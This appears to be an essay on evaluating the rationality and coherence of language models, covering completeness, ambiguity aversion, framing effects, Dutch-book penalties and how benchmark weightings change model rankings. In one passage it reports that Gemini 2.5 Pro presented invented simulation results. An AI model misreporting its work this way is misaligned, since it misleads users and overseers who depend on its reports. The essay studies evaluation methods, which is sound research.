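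The Linda problem is mainly a case of response mismatch, because critics dispute what people mean when they rank the options. The same problem arises when an evaluator uses first-word probabilities to measure a model's confidence. A model may assign a low probability to "yes" even when it doesn't doubt the statement, because it would normally begin with "Probably".

Researchers can misapply a norm for years without noticing. In one experiment, people had to choose between two equally likely diagnoses, h and not-h, using two symptoms, e and f. They knew that 65% of patients with h have e, and could learn one more figure. Most asked how common f is among patients with h. Researchers called this irrational because they thought people should ask how common e is among patients without h. Vincenzo Crupi and colleagues later showed that the popular choice was the best one for a Bayesian.

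For example, suppose the patient has both symptoms, and each unknown figure is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. With no more information, h is the better guess and is right 57% of the time. Learning how common e is in patients without h raises the expected success rate to 62%, but learning how common f is in patients with h raises it to 65%.

The drift test carries the same risk, because a model that starts out overconfident can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still get a negative score.

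According to Crupi and Girotto, psychologists have rarely needed to argue about arbitration, because they could investigate the other disputes by experiment or calculation. After this scrutiny, the conjunction fallacy still counted as an error, but the supposed error about symptoms did not. Some norms for models do raise the question of arbitration, as in the preface paradox and the cases below.

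### Whether an agent has to rank everything

Completeness is the norm that, for any two options, an agent should prefer one or be indifferent between them. The economist Robert Aumann suggested in 1962 that it was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory.

Suppose someone has offers of a teaching job (A) and a place in an orchestra (B), and can't say that either is better. The school then adds $500 a year to its offer (A+). The person prefers A+ to A but is still undecided between A+ and B. If A and B had been equal in value, the extra $500 would have made A+ the better offer. The person therefore finds the jobs incomparable rather than being indifferent between them, and that doesn't seem irrational.

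A test that forces a choice makes these preferences look faulty. Suppose an AI model has the same preferences and picks at random when it can't compare two options. It chooses A+ over A every time, A over B half the time, and A+ over B half the time. Three of the scores described earlier would treat it as follows:

- **Cycle rate:** If the evaluator asks about each pair once, the model will choose A over B and B over A+ a quarter of the time. Together with its preference for A+ over A, this makes a cycle. A model that answered every question at random would also have a cycle rate of 25%.
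- **Random utility model:** The two even splits imply that A, B and A+ have the same average utility. The fit would then predict an even split between A+ and A, which is wrong.
- **Mixture of rankings:** A model that used the ranking A+, A, B half the time and B, A+, A the other half would make exactly the same choices, so the evaluator might conclude that it had two viewpoints.

An evaluator can look for incomparability by improving one option slightly. When GPT-4o compared $3,000 with a car, it chose whichever option came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpreted this as indifference. If that is right, raising the amount to $3,100 should make it choose the money consistently. If the order still decides the answer over a wide range of amounts, incomparability is a better explanation than indifference, although a habit of choosing the first option could produce the same pattern. The ladder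 test also uses small improvements, but it lets a model pass by choosing each option half the time throughout.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested completeness by asking models to answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent" to questions about money and ethics. They counted replies such as "incomparable" as violations, along with choices that changed with the order of the options. Replies such as "incomparable" do violate the axiom, but whether they are irrational depends on whether completeness is the right norm.

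The main argument for completeness is that an agent without it can trade its way to a worse position. Someone who holds A+ might swap it for B, since B is no worse, and then swap B for A, since A is no worse than B. They end up with A when they could have kept A+. One reply is that the agent can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up. That requires memory, so a model that starts each conversation afresh could still make both trades.

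### Known and unknown risks

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a case that challenges the idea that people should have a precise probability for everything. *Risk, ambiguity and quantum decision theory* (2007) gives a simple version. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A person picks an urn and a colour, and wins $100 if a ball drawn from that urn is that colour. Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the urn with known proportions.

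No single set of probabilities explains preferring the known urn both for a bet on red and for a bet on black. The first preference implies that red has a probability below 50% in the unknown urn, and the second implies the same for black, so the two probabilities would sum to less than 100%.

Suppose someone would pay at most $40 for a bet on either colour from the unknown urn. If they would also sell either bet for $40, a bettor can make a Dutch book against them by buying both. But a cautious person might buy at $40 and sell only at $60, and then nobody can guarantee a profit from them. De Finetti's theorem assumes a single price for buying and selling. An evaluator who demands one probability for each event makes the same assumption, because a model can't reply "between 40% and 60%".

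Howard Raiffa argued against this kind of caution. If you toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, you have a 50% chance of winning from the unknown urn whatever it contains, so the unknown urn is as good as the known one. A defender of caution can answer that once the coin lands, you again hold a bet on one colour with an unknown chance of winning.

The choice of norm strongly affects how rational people appear. In the budget experiment that Dembo and colleagues analysed, participants knew that one of three states had a probability of one-third, but not how the remaining two-thirds was divided between the other two. More than twice as many participants scored above 0.9 under a standard that permits aversion to unknown risks as under expected utility.

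Tak and colleagues gave small open models a choice between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and one with 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Drawing a red ball won the same prize from either urn. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people typically do. One version of Olmo3-7B mostly followed the order in which the options appeared, which made it seem neutral.

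This result doesn't establish Ellsberg's pattern, because only red balls won. A model that gave red a 49% chance in the unknown urn would choose the known urn every time and be coherent. A model that was indifferent between the urns could also choose the known one every time, since it had to pick one. A better test would use both colours as winning colours, in separate bets, and raise the prize for the unknown urn slightly, say from $30 to $31. A model that still chose the known urn for both colours would have to give each colour less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, which no single set of probabilities allows.

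The models' preference for the known urn also varied with factors that have no bearing on the urns. Qwen3-4B chose the known urn less often when the researchers altered its internal activity to represent sadness, but slightly more often when they prompted it to act sad. Even if aversion to unknown risks is rational, it is hard to defend these shifts as reflecting a settled attitude towards such risks.

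### When wording and context carry information

Most researchers agree that an answer shouldn't depend on how a question is worded if the meaning is the same, but they disagree about when two wordings mean the same thing. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that two logically equivalent descriptions can give a listener different information, because the speaker had a reason to choose one of them.

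Suppose people call a glass "half empty" 70% of the time if it used to be full and 30% of the time if it used to be empty, and otherwise call it "half full". A listener who thinks both histories equally likely should conclude from "half empty" that there is a 70% chance the glass used to be full, and from "half full" that there is a 30% chance. A listener who gave the same answer in both cases would be ignoring evidence.

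An evaluator can remove this kind of information by telling the model that a coin toss decided the wording. If the model has no reason to doubt this and its answers still differ, the difference is an error. Some changes don't need this precaution, such as a user's remark about having had coffee, which contains no information about tomorrow's stock returns.

The available options can carry information too. *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, discusses an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket, but takes an apple if there are two. Adding an apple reverses the guest's choice between an apple and nothing, which violates a standard consistency norm. The violation disappears if we describe the single apple as "the last apple", because taking it would be rude.

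However, redescribing options can excuse too much. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would have no cycle if "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" counted as different options. To justify such a distinction, an evaluator needs a reason that also applies to other cases. Good manners are such a reason, because an evaluator can also use them to predict whether the guest will take the last pear.

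A study of prices includes both legitimate and suspicious changes. Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for the lowest price at which it would sell small items such as a mug, and the highest price it would pay for them:

| Situation | Average price |
|---|---|
| Buying the item | $7.89 |
| Selling an item it has just been given | $5.17 |
| Selling an unexpected gift that someone has asked to buy | $4.13 |
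| Selling an item it bought and now wants to get rid of | $3.84 |

An owner who wants to get rid of something can reasonably accept less for it, so the difference between $5.17 and $3.84 needn't be inconsistent. The gap between buying and selling prices is harder to justify, because a trader could sell the model an item for $7.89, buy it back for $5.17 and keep $2.72. People usually make the opposite error and demand more to sell something than they would pay for it. The researchers suggest that models may be giving an estimate of a fair price instead of their own limit. This would be a response mismatch, but the trader could still make money if the model acted on its answers.

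### Whether the theory suits language models

A norm that is right for people might not suit a language model, which has no money to lose and may have no wants of its own. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025) that rational agents need not obey expected utility theory, and that the theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. They propose judging an AI system by standards that fit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. An assistant that recommends a cheap flight to one user and a comfortable one to another isn't inconsistent by such standards, because it is serving different people.

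Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether it preferred to receive $20 or $30. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it was an AI without personal preferences and couldn't receive money. It then considered what answer the user expected and concluded that it should reply "Indifferent", but chose the $30. An evaluator would record a sensible preference for more money, although the model's reasoning was mostly about how to answer a test.

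Some of their other questions avoided this problem by telling the model to maximise its monetary gain. Those questions tested whether it could pursue a given goal consistently, not whether it had coherent goals of its own. Across all the tests, models that reasoned before answering broke fewer axioms than models that didn't.

A defender of the theory can reply that it is useful whether or not a model really wants anything. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o predicted most of its choices on new pairs. And if a model spends a company's money, the company loses when the model's purchases conflict. This reply works best for tasks with a stated goal and a single user, and gives less support to tests that ask a model what it would like for itself.

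### Whether consistency is a requirement at all

Philosophers also ask whether anyone has a reason to be consistent as such. Brown (2024), in *Is Rationality Normative for Reasoning?*, distinguishes responding correctly to evidence and other reasons from having attitudes that fit together. The dispute is only about the second. Brown sets out three objections that Niko Kolodny raised in 2005 to the idea that people have a reason to make their attitudes fit together.

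One objection to consistency norms is that they would let people create reasons out of nothing. Suppose I believe I have decisive reason to eat your car. Consistency seems to require that I intend to eat it, but my belief surely gives me no reason to do so. The standard reply is that consistency requires me either to form the intention or to drop the belief, without favouring one over the other. Similarly, a Dutch book shows that some of a model's probabilities have to change but not which ones. Kolodny argued that the standard reply can't cover every requirement of rationality.

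He also argued that nobody has found a general answer to the question "Why be rational?" Consistency can help people find the truth or get what they want, but not always. Arkes and colleagues describe a study of what 125 academics, almost all of them economists, believed about a screening test for prostate cancer. The correlation between the consistency and accuracy of their beliefs was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. This is a single study on one subject, but it shows that more consistent beliefs don't always tend to be more accurate.

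Kolodny's remaining objection is that people don't treat consistency with their other beliefs as a reason, beyond the evidence, to believe something. Someone who sees strong evidence that the economy will shrink believes it because of that evidence.

Nadeem Hussain and Alex Worsnip reply that consistency gives people reasons about how to reason, not reasons for particular beliefs or intentions. Worsnip argues that when a combination of attitudes is incoherent, its incoherence is a reason to rule it out when deliberating. I therefore get no reason to eat your car, and consistency doesn't have to count as evidence about the economy. Both compare "Why be rational?" to "Why be moral?" and suggest that neither question needs an answer from outside.

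Brown objects that this view gives up the main reason for thinking that consistency matters. We criticise people for holding contradictory beliefs even when they aren't reasoning about them, but on this view the contradiction itself gives no grounds for criticism. He also thinks more ordinary reasons can explain why we should avoid incoherence when we deliberate, such as that coherence makes us easier to understand and reason with. He concludes that Hussain and Worsnip haven't given a reason to accept their view, though he doesn't claim to have proved it false.

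Those ordinary reasons are enough to justify many tests of language models. Someone who plans a trip over several conversations needs the dates and prices to agree, whether or not the model has any reason of its own to be consistent. But agreement would be unhelpful to a user who asks for ten different endings to a story.

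## Whether a score needs a prior account of which deviations matter

Suppose a clinic gives a preventive treatment to every patient whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%. It asks two models about the same patient, using two wordings that mean the same thing. Everyone agrees that both wordings should get the same answer, but neither model manages it:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 9% and 11% | 45% and 65% |
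| Gap in percentage points | 2 | 20 |
| Gap in log-odds | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Guaranteed profit per unit staked | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Does the wording change the treatment? | Yes | No |

B is more inconsistent by every measure of size, but only A's inconsistency changes what happens to the patient. In such cases, some people who score models rely on the axioms of probability and preference, some weight each error by the decisions it affects, and some compare a model with the best it could do within its limits. Others would report each kind of violation separately and never add them up.

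### What the theorems settle

Andrews makes the best case for relying on the axioms. Savage's theorem requires an agent's preferences between all conceivable options, which nobody can collect, so Andrews uses theorems by de Finetti, Afriat, and Echenique and Saito that apply to a finite set of answers. Each theorem gives a penalty that should be zero only if the answers satisfy the axioms.

The full consistency test has two advantages over a list of hand-picked checks. It finds every violation in a given set of answers, including violations of norms that the list leaves out. The evaluator also doesn't have to say which probabilities or values the model should have, so people who disagree about those can accept the same result.

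Both advantages concern a score of zero, which models rarely reach. Even the most coherent of the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested allowed a bettor a small profit. In practice, evaluators compare models that are all somewhat incoherent, and the theorems don't rank those. If a penalty is zero only for coherent answers, its square is too, but the two can rank incoherent models differently. Suppose one model has penalties of 0.10 and 0 on two sets of questions, and another has 0.06 on both. The first model has the lower average penalty (0.05 against 0.06), but the second has the lower average squared penalty (0.0036 against 0.0050).

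Andrews's preference for penalties that change smoothly is sensible if the aim is to train a model, but it doesn't follow from the axioms.

A defender of the axioms can reply that different penalties often produce the same ranking when the differences between models are large. For example, if each stake is capped instead of the total, the profit depends on the sum of the adjustments needed for coherence instead of the largest one. For 14 events, that sum is between one and 14 times the largest adjustment. GPT-OSS-120B's average profit was 0.002 with a cap on the total stake, so it would be at most 0.029 with a cap on each stake. Mistral Small 3.2's average profit was 0.199 with a cap on the total stake and would be at least that high with a cap on each stake. The two models would therefore rank in the same order under either cap.

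But this guarantee doesn't extend to log-odds. Answers of 0.1% and 1% differ by less than one percentage point, while model B's answers differ by 20. Yet in log-odds, the gap between 0.1% and 1% is 2.3, almost three times model B's.

### Other choices behind the number

Evaluators also have to choose which norms and questions to include. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites a definition of a rational agent with four axioms: basing answers on information, being logically consistent, ignoring irrelevant context, and being able to rank options. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) lists 64 "elements of rationality". Andrews suggests having a second model write new questions based on where the first has failed. This should find more errors, but two models tested this way would face different questions, so an evaluator couldn't compare their scores directly.

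Even a pass or fail verdict needs a tolerance. Suppose a coherent forecaster believes three outcomes each have a probability of exactly one-third but reports whole percentages. The three answers of 33% sum to 99%, so rounding alone lets a bettor make a Dutch book against the forecaster. The tolerance also affects how common inconsistency appears. GPT-OSS-120B would fail on eight times as many stock-days with a profit threshold of 0.001 as with one of 0.01.

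Violations can also have different causes, and an evaluator has to decide whether all of them count. Andrews would count every violation that comes from rewording, while Potash subtracts rewording noise to find the incoherence that remains. Counting everything suits an evaluator who wants to know what users will encounter, but one who wants to know whether averaging several answers would solve the problem would do better to subtract the noise.

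### Weighting errors by decisions

The clinic could count an inconsistency only if it changes the treatment, though a changed decision isn't always harmful. Suppose treatment provides 9 units of benefit to a patient who would otherwise have a heart attack and does 1 unit of harm to a patient who would not. At a risk of r, the average benefit is 9r − (1 − r), or 10r − 1, which is positive when the risk is above 10%.

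If the patient's correct risk is 11%, model A's answer of 9% leads the clinic to withhold a treatment worth 0.1 units on average. If the correct risk is exactly 10%, the change of treatment does no harm, because the two options are equally good. If the correct risk is 5%, both of model B's answers lead to treatment, which loses 0.5 units on average, and the clinic sees no sign of the error because the decision never changes. Measuring the harm from errors therefore requires the correct answers, but consistency scores are meant to work without them.

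An evaluator without an answer key can still count how often rewording would change a decision, but the count depends on the decision threshold. If the clinic treated only patients with a risk above 50%, rewording would change the treatment based on B's answers but not the treatment based on A's.

Evaluators make assumptions about users' thresholds whether they use decision weights or the usual scales, so the usual scales don't avoid the objection that a general-purpose model serves many users and nobody knows all their thresholds. If users' thresholds were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, rewording would change the decision for 2% of users with model A and 20% with model B. These figures equal the gaps in percentage points, so an evaluator who scores by percentage points is in effect treating all thresholds as equally common. The log-odds scale gives a threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 −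 t)), so a threshold of 10% counts almost three times as much as one of 50%.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* makes its weighting explicit. The paper argues that what matters in scientific discovery is whether relying on a model's beliefs leads to worse experiments, not whether the beliefs break the rules of probability. To measure the distance between the correct probabilities and the model's, it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

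divergence = sum over hypotheses of correct probability × log(correct probability / model's probability)

Swapping the correct and model probabilities gives another common measure, which can reverse the ranking of two errors:

| Error | Correct probabilities | Model's probabilities | Divergence | Divergence with the two swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly ruling out a plausible hypothesis | 50%, 50% | 99%, 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
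| Failing to rule out an implausible one | 99%, 1% | 50%, 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |

The researchers chose the version that penalises ruling out a hypothesis too early, which they considered the worse mistake in science. Someone who has to pay for every extra experiment might choose the other version.

The intended use also determines which inconsistencies an evaluator can ignore. When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, nearly every combination of model and norm produced violations in more than half of the scenarios. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. The researchers accepted these rates because their scientific agent would receive all its evidence in one conversation. The violations across conversations would still matter to the separate users that Andrews and Sarkar had in mind.

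### Stating the utility first

Another approach is to decide what each outcome is worth, then measure how much value the model loses. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, did this as follows:

1. For mathematics and code, give a correct answer a utility of 1 and a wrong one 0. For chatbot replies, have a judge compare the model's reply with a reference reply, and give 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.
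2. Sample 64 answers to each question and average their utility.
3. Subtract this average from the utility that a perfectly rational reasoner would get. For mathematics and code, that is 1. For chatbot replies, a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, stands in for the rational reasoner.

The judge was either the tested model itself or an outside model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This choice had a large effect on the utility lost on two collections of chatbot prompts:

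| Model | UltraFeedback, own judge | UltraFeedback, outside judge | AlpacaEval, own judge | AlpacaEval, outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.119 | 0.221 | 0.122 | 0.402 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.034 | 0.208 | 0.133 | 0.361 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.068 | 0.215 | 0.007 | 0.166 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.069 | 0.122 | −0.002 | 0.079 |

On UltraFeedback, the small Qwen model lost the least utility by its own judgement, but the large one lost the least according to the outside judge. Qian and He suggest that models may favour their own replies. The outside judge might also favour DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from its own family, which would make every other model's loss look larger.

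The value assigned to a tie also matters. Suppose one model wins 40% of its comparisons and loses the rest, while another always ties. The second scores higher if a tie is worth 0.5, but the first scores higher if it is worth 0.3. This approach lets readers see such assumptions and change them.

For mathematics and code, the lost utility is the share of wrong answers. Qwen2.5 72B lost 0.042 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 0.885 on the competition problems in MathArena. Qian and He conclude that its reasoning becomes less rational as tasks get harder. But the competition problems may have been beyond the model's abilities, however well it used them. Qian and He define their rational reasoner by the best performance that any setting of the model's parameters could achieve, which is a much higher standard than the best this model could do.

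### Comparing a model with the best it could do

Several philosophers and psychologists have argued that a standard of rationality should take an agent's limits into account. Gilbert Harman argued in 1986 that people should avoid cluttering their minds with trivial consequences of their beliefs. Someone who believes that today is Tuesday has no reason to work through the endless list of statements that follow. This excuses people for consequences they never consider. It is a weaker excuse for a model that is asked about two statements and gives contradictory answers, although searching for every possible conflict before answering would also waste effort.

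In the same year, Christopher Cherniak proposed that a rational agent has to make some, but not all, of the inferences that follow from its beliefs. He pointed out that checking even a modest set of beliefs for consistency can be impossible. A truth table for 138 independent claims has 2¹³⁸ rows, and a computer that checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton would need longer than the age of the universe to check them all.

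Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned this idea into a calculation, which they call resource rationality. The best strategy is the one with the highest value of

expected utility of the result − cost of the time and computation used

In Qian and He's results, Tülu 3 8B got 85.8% of GSM8K problems wrong when it couldn't reason first, 15.2% wrong with up to 256 tokens of reasoning, and 12.3% wrong with up to 2,048. If the model used all of the extra 1,792 tokens, the final gain of 2.9 percentage points would justify them only if a correct answer were worth at least about 34 times as much as those tokens. For a user who values correct answers less than that, stopping at 256 tokens is the better strategy, even though it produces more errors.

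This approach evaluates the procedure instead of the answers. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* traces this distinction to the economist Herbert Simon, and asks whether we can criticise agents for an incoherent answer that they reached by the best procedure available to them. If we can't, two models that give identical answers may deserve different grades, because one of them could have used a better procedure.

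The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a limit. In the harder protein world of *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed partly because the researchers hadn't let it run code. That limit doesn't excuse it for reporting invented simulation results, since it could have reported that it couldn't run a simulation.

Similarly, lack of memory does not excuse GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence about stock returns across separate sessions, because a fixed formula applied to the same 60 past returns would have produced coherent answers in every session without memory.

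A resource-relative score helps a developer decide whether a better procedure or more computation is worth trying. It is less useful to the clinic's patients, who suffer the same harm from a wrong answer whether or not the model could have avoided it.

### The weights inside composite benchmarks

Some benchmarks combine many aspects of rationality. Raman and colleagues produce a report card and let users decide which parts matter. One user might want a model to be as rational as possible, while another might want it to make the same mistakes as people so that it can stand in for them in an experiment. The researchers wrote questions for 49 of their 64 elements of rationality and tested 14 models. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, performed best.

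Even if users do the grading, a score still depends partly on the researchers' judgements. If a user counted all 64 elements equally, the 14 elements for basic skills, such as addition and understanding other people's beliefs, would together have seven times the weight of the two that test whether an agent's own preferences are transitive. The researchers also assigned each question a grade level for difficulty, and describe their choices as "somewhat arbitrary".

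Users can also choose how to combine results from different subjects. Suppose one model gets 90% of finance questions and 50% of medical questions right, while another gets 70% of both right. Their averages are the same, but the second model does better on the benchmark's robustness measure, which uses each model's worst subject.

Which answers count as correct also depends on assumptions. Raman and colleagues assume that an agent values every extra dollar equally, so the correct choice between a certain $50 and a 50% chance of $110 is the gamble, which is worth $55 on average. A cautious agent could prefer the $50 and still be coherent. The researchers say they chose this standard because it is easy to understand, not because it is right in all circumstances.

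Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, instead use risk questionnaires on which a model counts as more rational the less willing it is to take risks. A model that changed from treating every dollar equally to being very cautious would therefore become less rational by Raman and colleagues' standard but more rational on these questionnaires. Zhou and colleagues also count a preference for earlier rewards as less rational, although an impatient agent can be coherent.

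The overall score for cognitive science is the plain average of 17 scales. On at least four of these, the model describes its own thinking, for example by rating how much it relies on reason, so it can raise its score by describing itself favourably. The four-card selection task appears in two versions, so it has twice the weight of causal reasoning, which has one scale.

One of the 17 scales measures the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's influence over events. The table shows how the averages would change if it counted three times:

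| Model | Illusion of control (1 is best) | Average of 17 scales | Average if illusion of control counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| o1 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-32B trained on DeepSeek R1's answers | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Qwen-32B | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

With triple weight, DeepSeek V3 would fall from first to third, and the original Qwen-32B would rise from near the bottom to second. That weighting might suit someone choosing a model to advise gamblers. The researchers would also need to justify equal weight if they wanted the average to measure rationality in general.

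### Ranking models without weights

An evaluator can avoid such choices by publishing a separate result for each norm, without a total. Readers can then apply their own weights and see declines on one norm that a large improvement on another would offset in a total. But people often have to choose one model, and if they have only separate results, they will weigh them informally, which is harder for others to check than a stated formula.

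A profile does allow some rankings without weights. One model is better than another if it is no worse on every norm and better on at least one. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5-turbo in this way on all four of Fluri and colleagues' forecasting checks. But the more measures there are, the harder this becomes. If two models' scores were unrelated and never tied, the chance that one of them would win on all n measures is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. The table applies the rule to three sets of results:

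| Results | Measures | Pairs of models ranked | Expected share if scores were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues' misfits for flights, apartments and hotels | 3 | 9 of 15 | 25% |
| Qian and He's lost utility, with the outside judge for chatbot replies | 6 | 3 of 6 | 3% |
| Zhou and colleagues' cognitive science scales | 17 | 0 of 15 | Under 0.01% |

With the first two sets, the rule ranks more pairs than would be expected by chance, because a model that does well on one measure tends to do well on others. With 17 scales, it can't rank any pair. For example, o1 did better than GPT-4o on nine scales and equally well on six, but slightly worse on one and much worse on the illusion of control. Andrews and Sarkar could separate almost all of their pairs of models with a single total, but only because their choice of events and stake cap had already fixed the weights.

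Random variation can also prevent a ranking. Qwen2.5 72B lost less utility than Qwen2.5 7B on five of Qian and He's six measures. On the sixth, a coding test called HumanEval, it lost more (0.270 against 0.251), but the difference is well within the margin of error. If we treat differences that small as ties, the rule ranks five of the six pairs instead of three, but someone has to choose the tolerance.

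A middle way is to ask which weights would reverse a ranking. DeepSeek V3 scores higher than Qwen-32B on Zhou and colleagues' average unless the illusion of control scale gets at least 2.8 times the weight of each other scale. People who disagree about the exact weights may still agree that 2.8 times is too much.

The clinic could use the same method if it hadn't settled on a threshold. Model A's inconsistency changes the treatment only for thresholds between 9% and 11%, and model B's only for thresholds between 45% and 65%. If the clinic knew that its threshold would be below 40%, rewording might change the treatment with A but never with B, so the clinic could prefer B on this norm without knowing the exact threshold.
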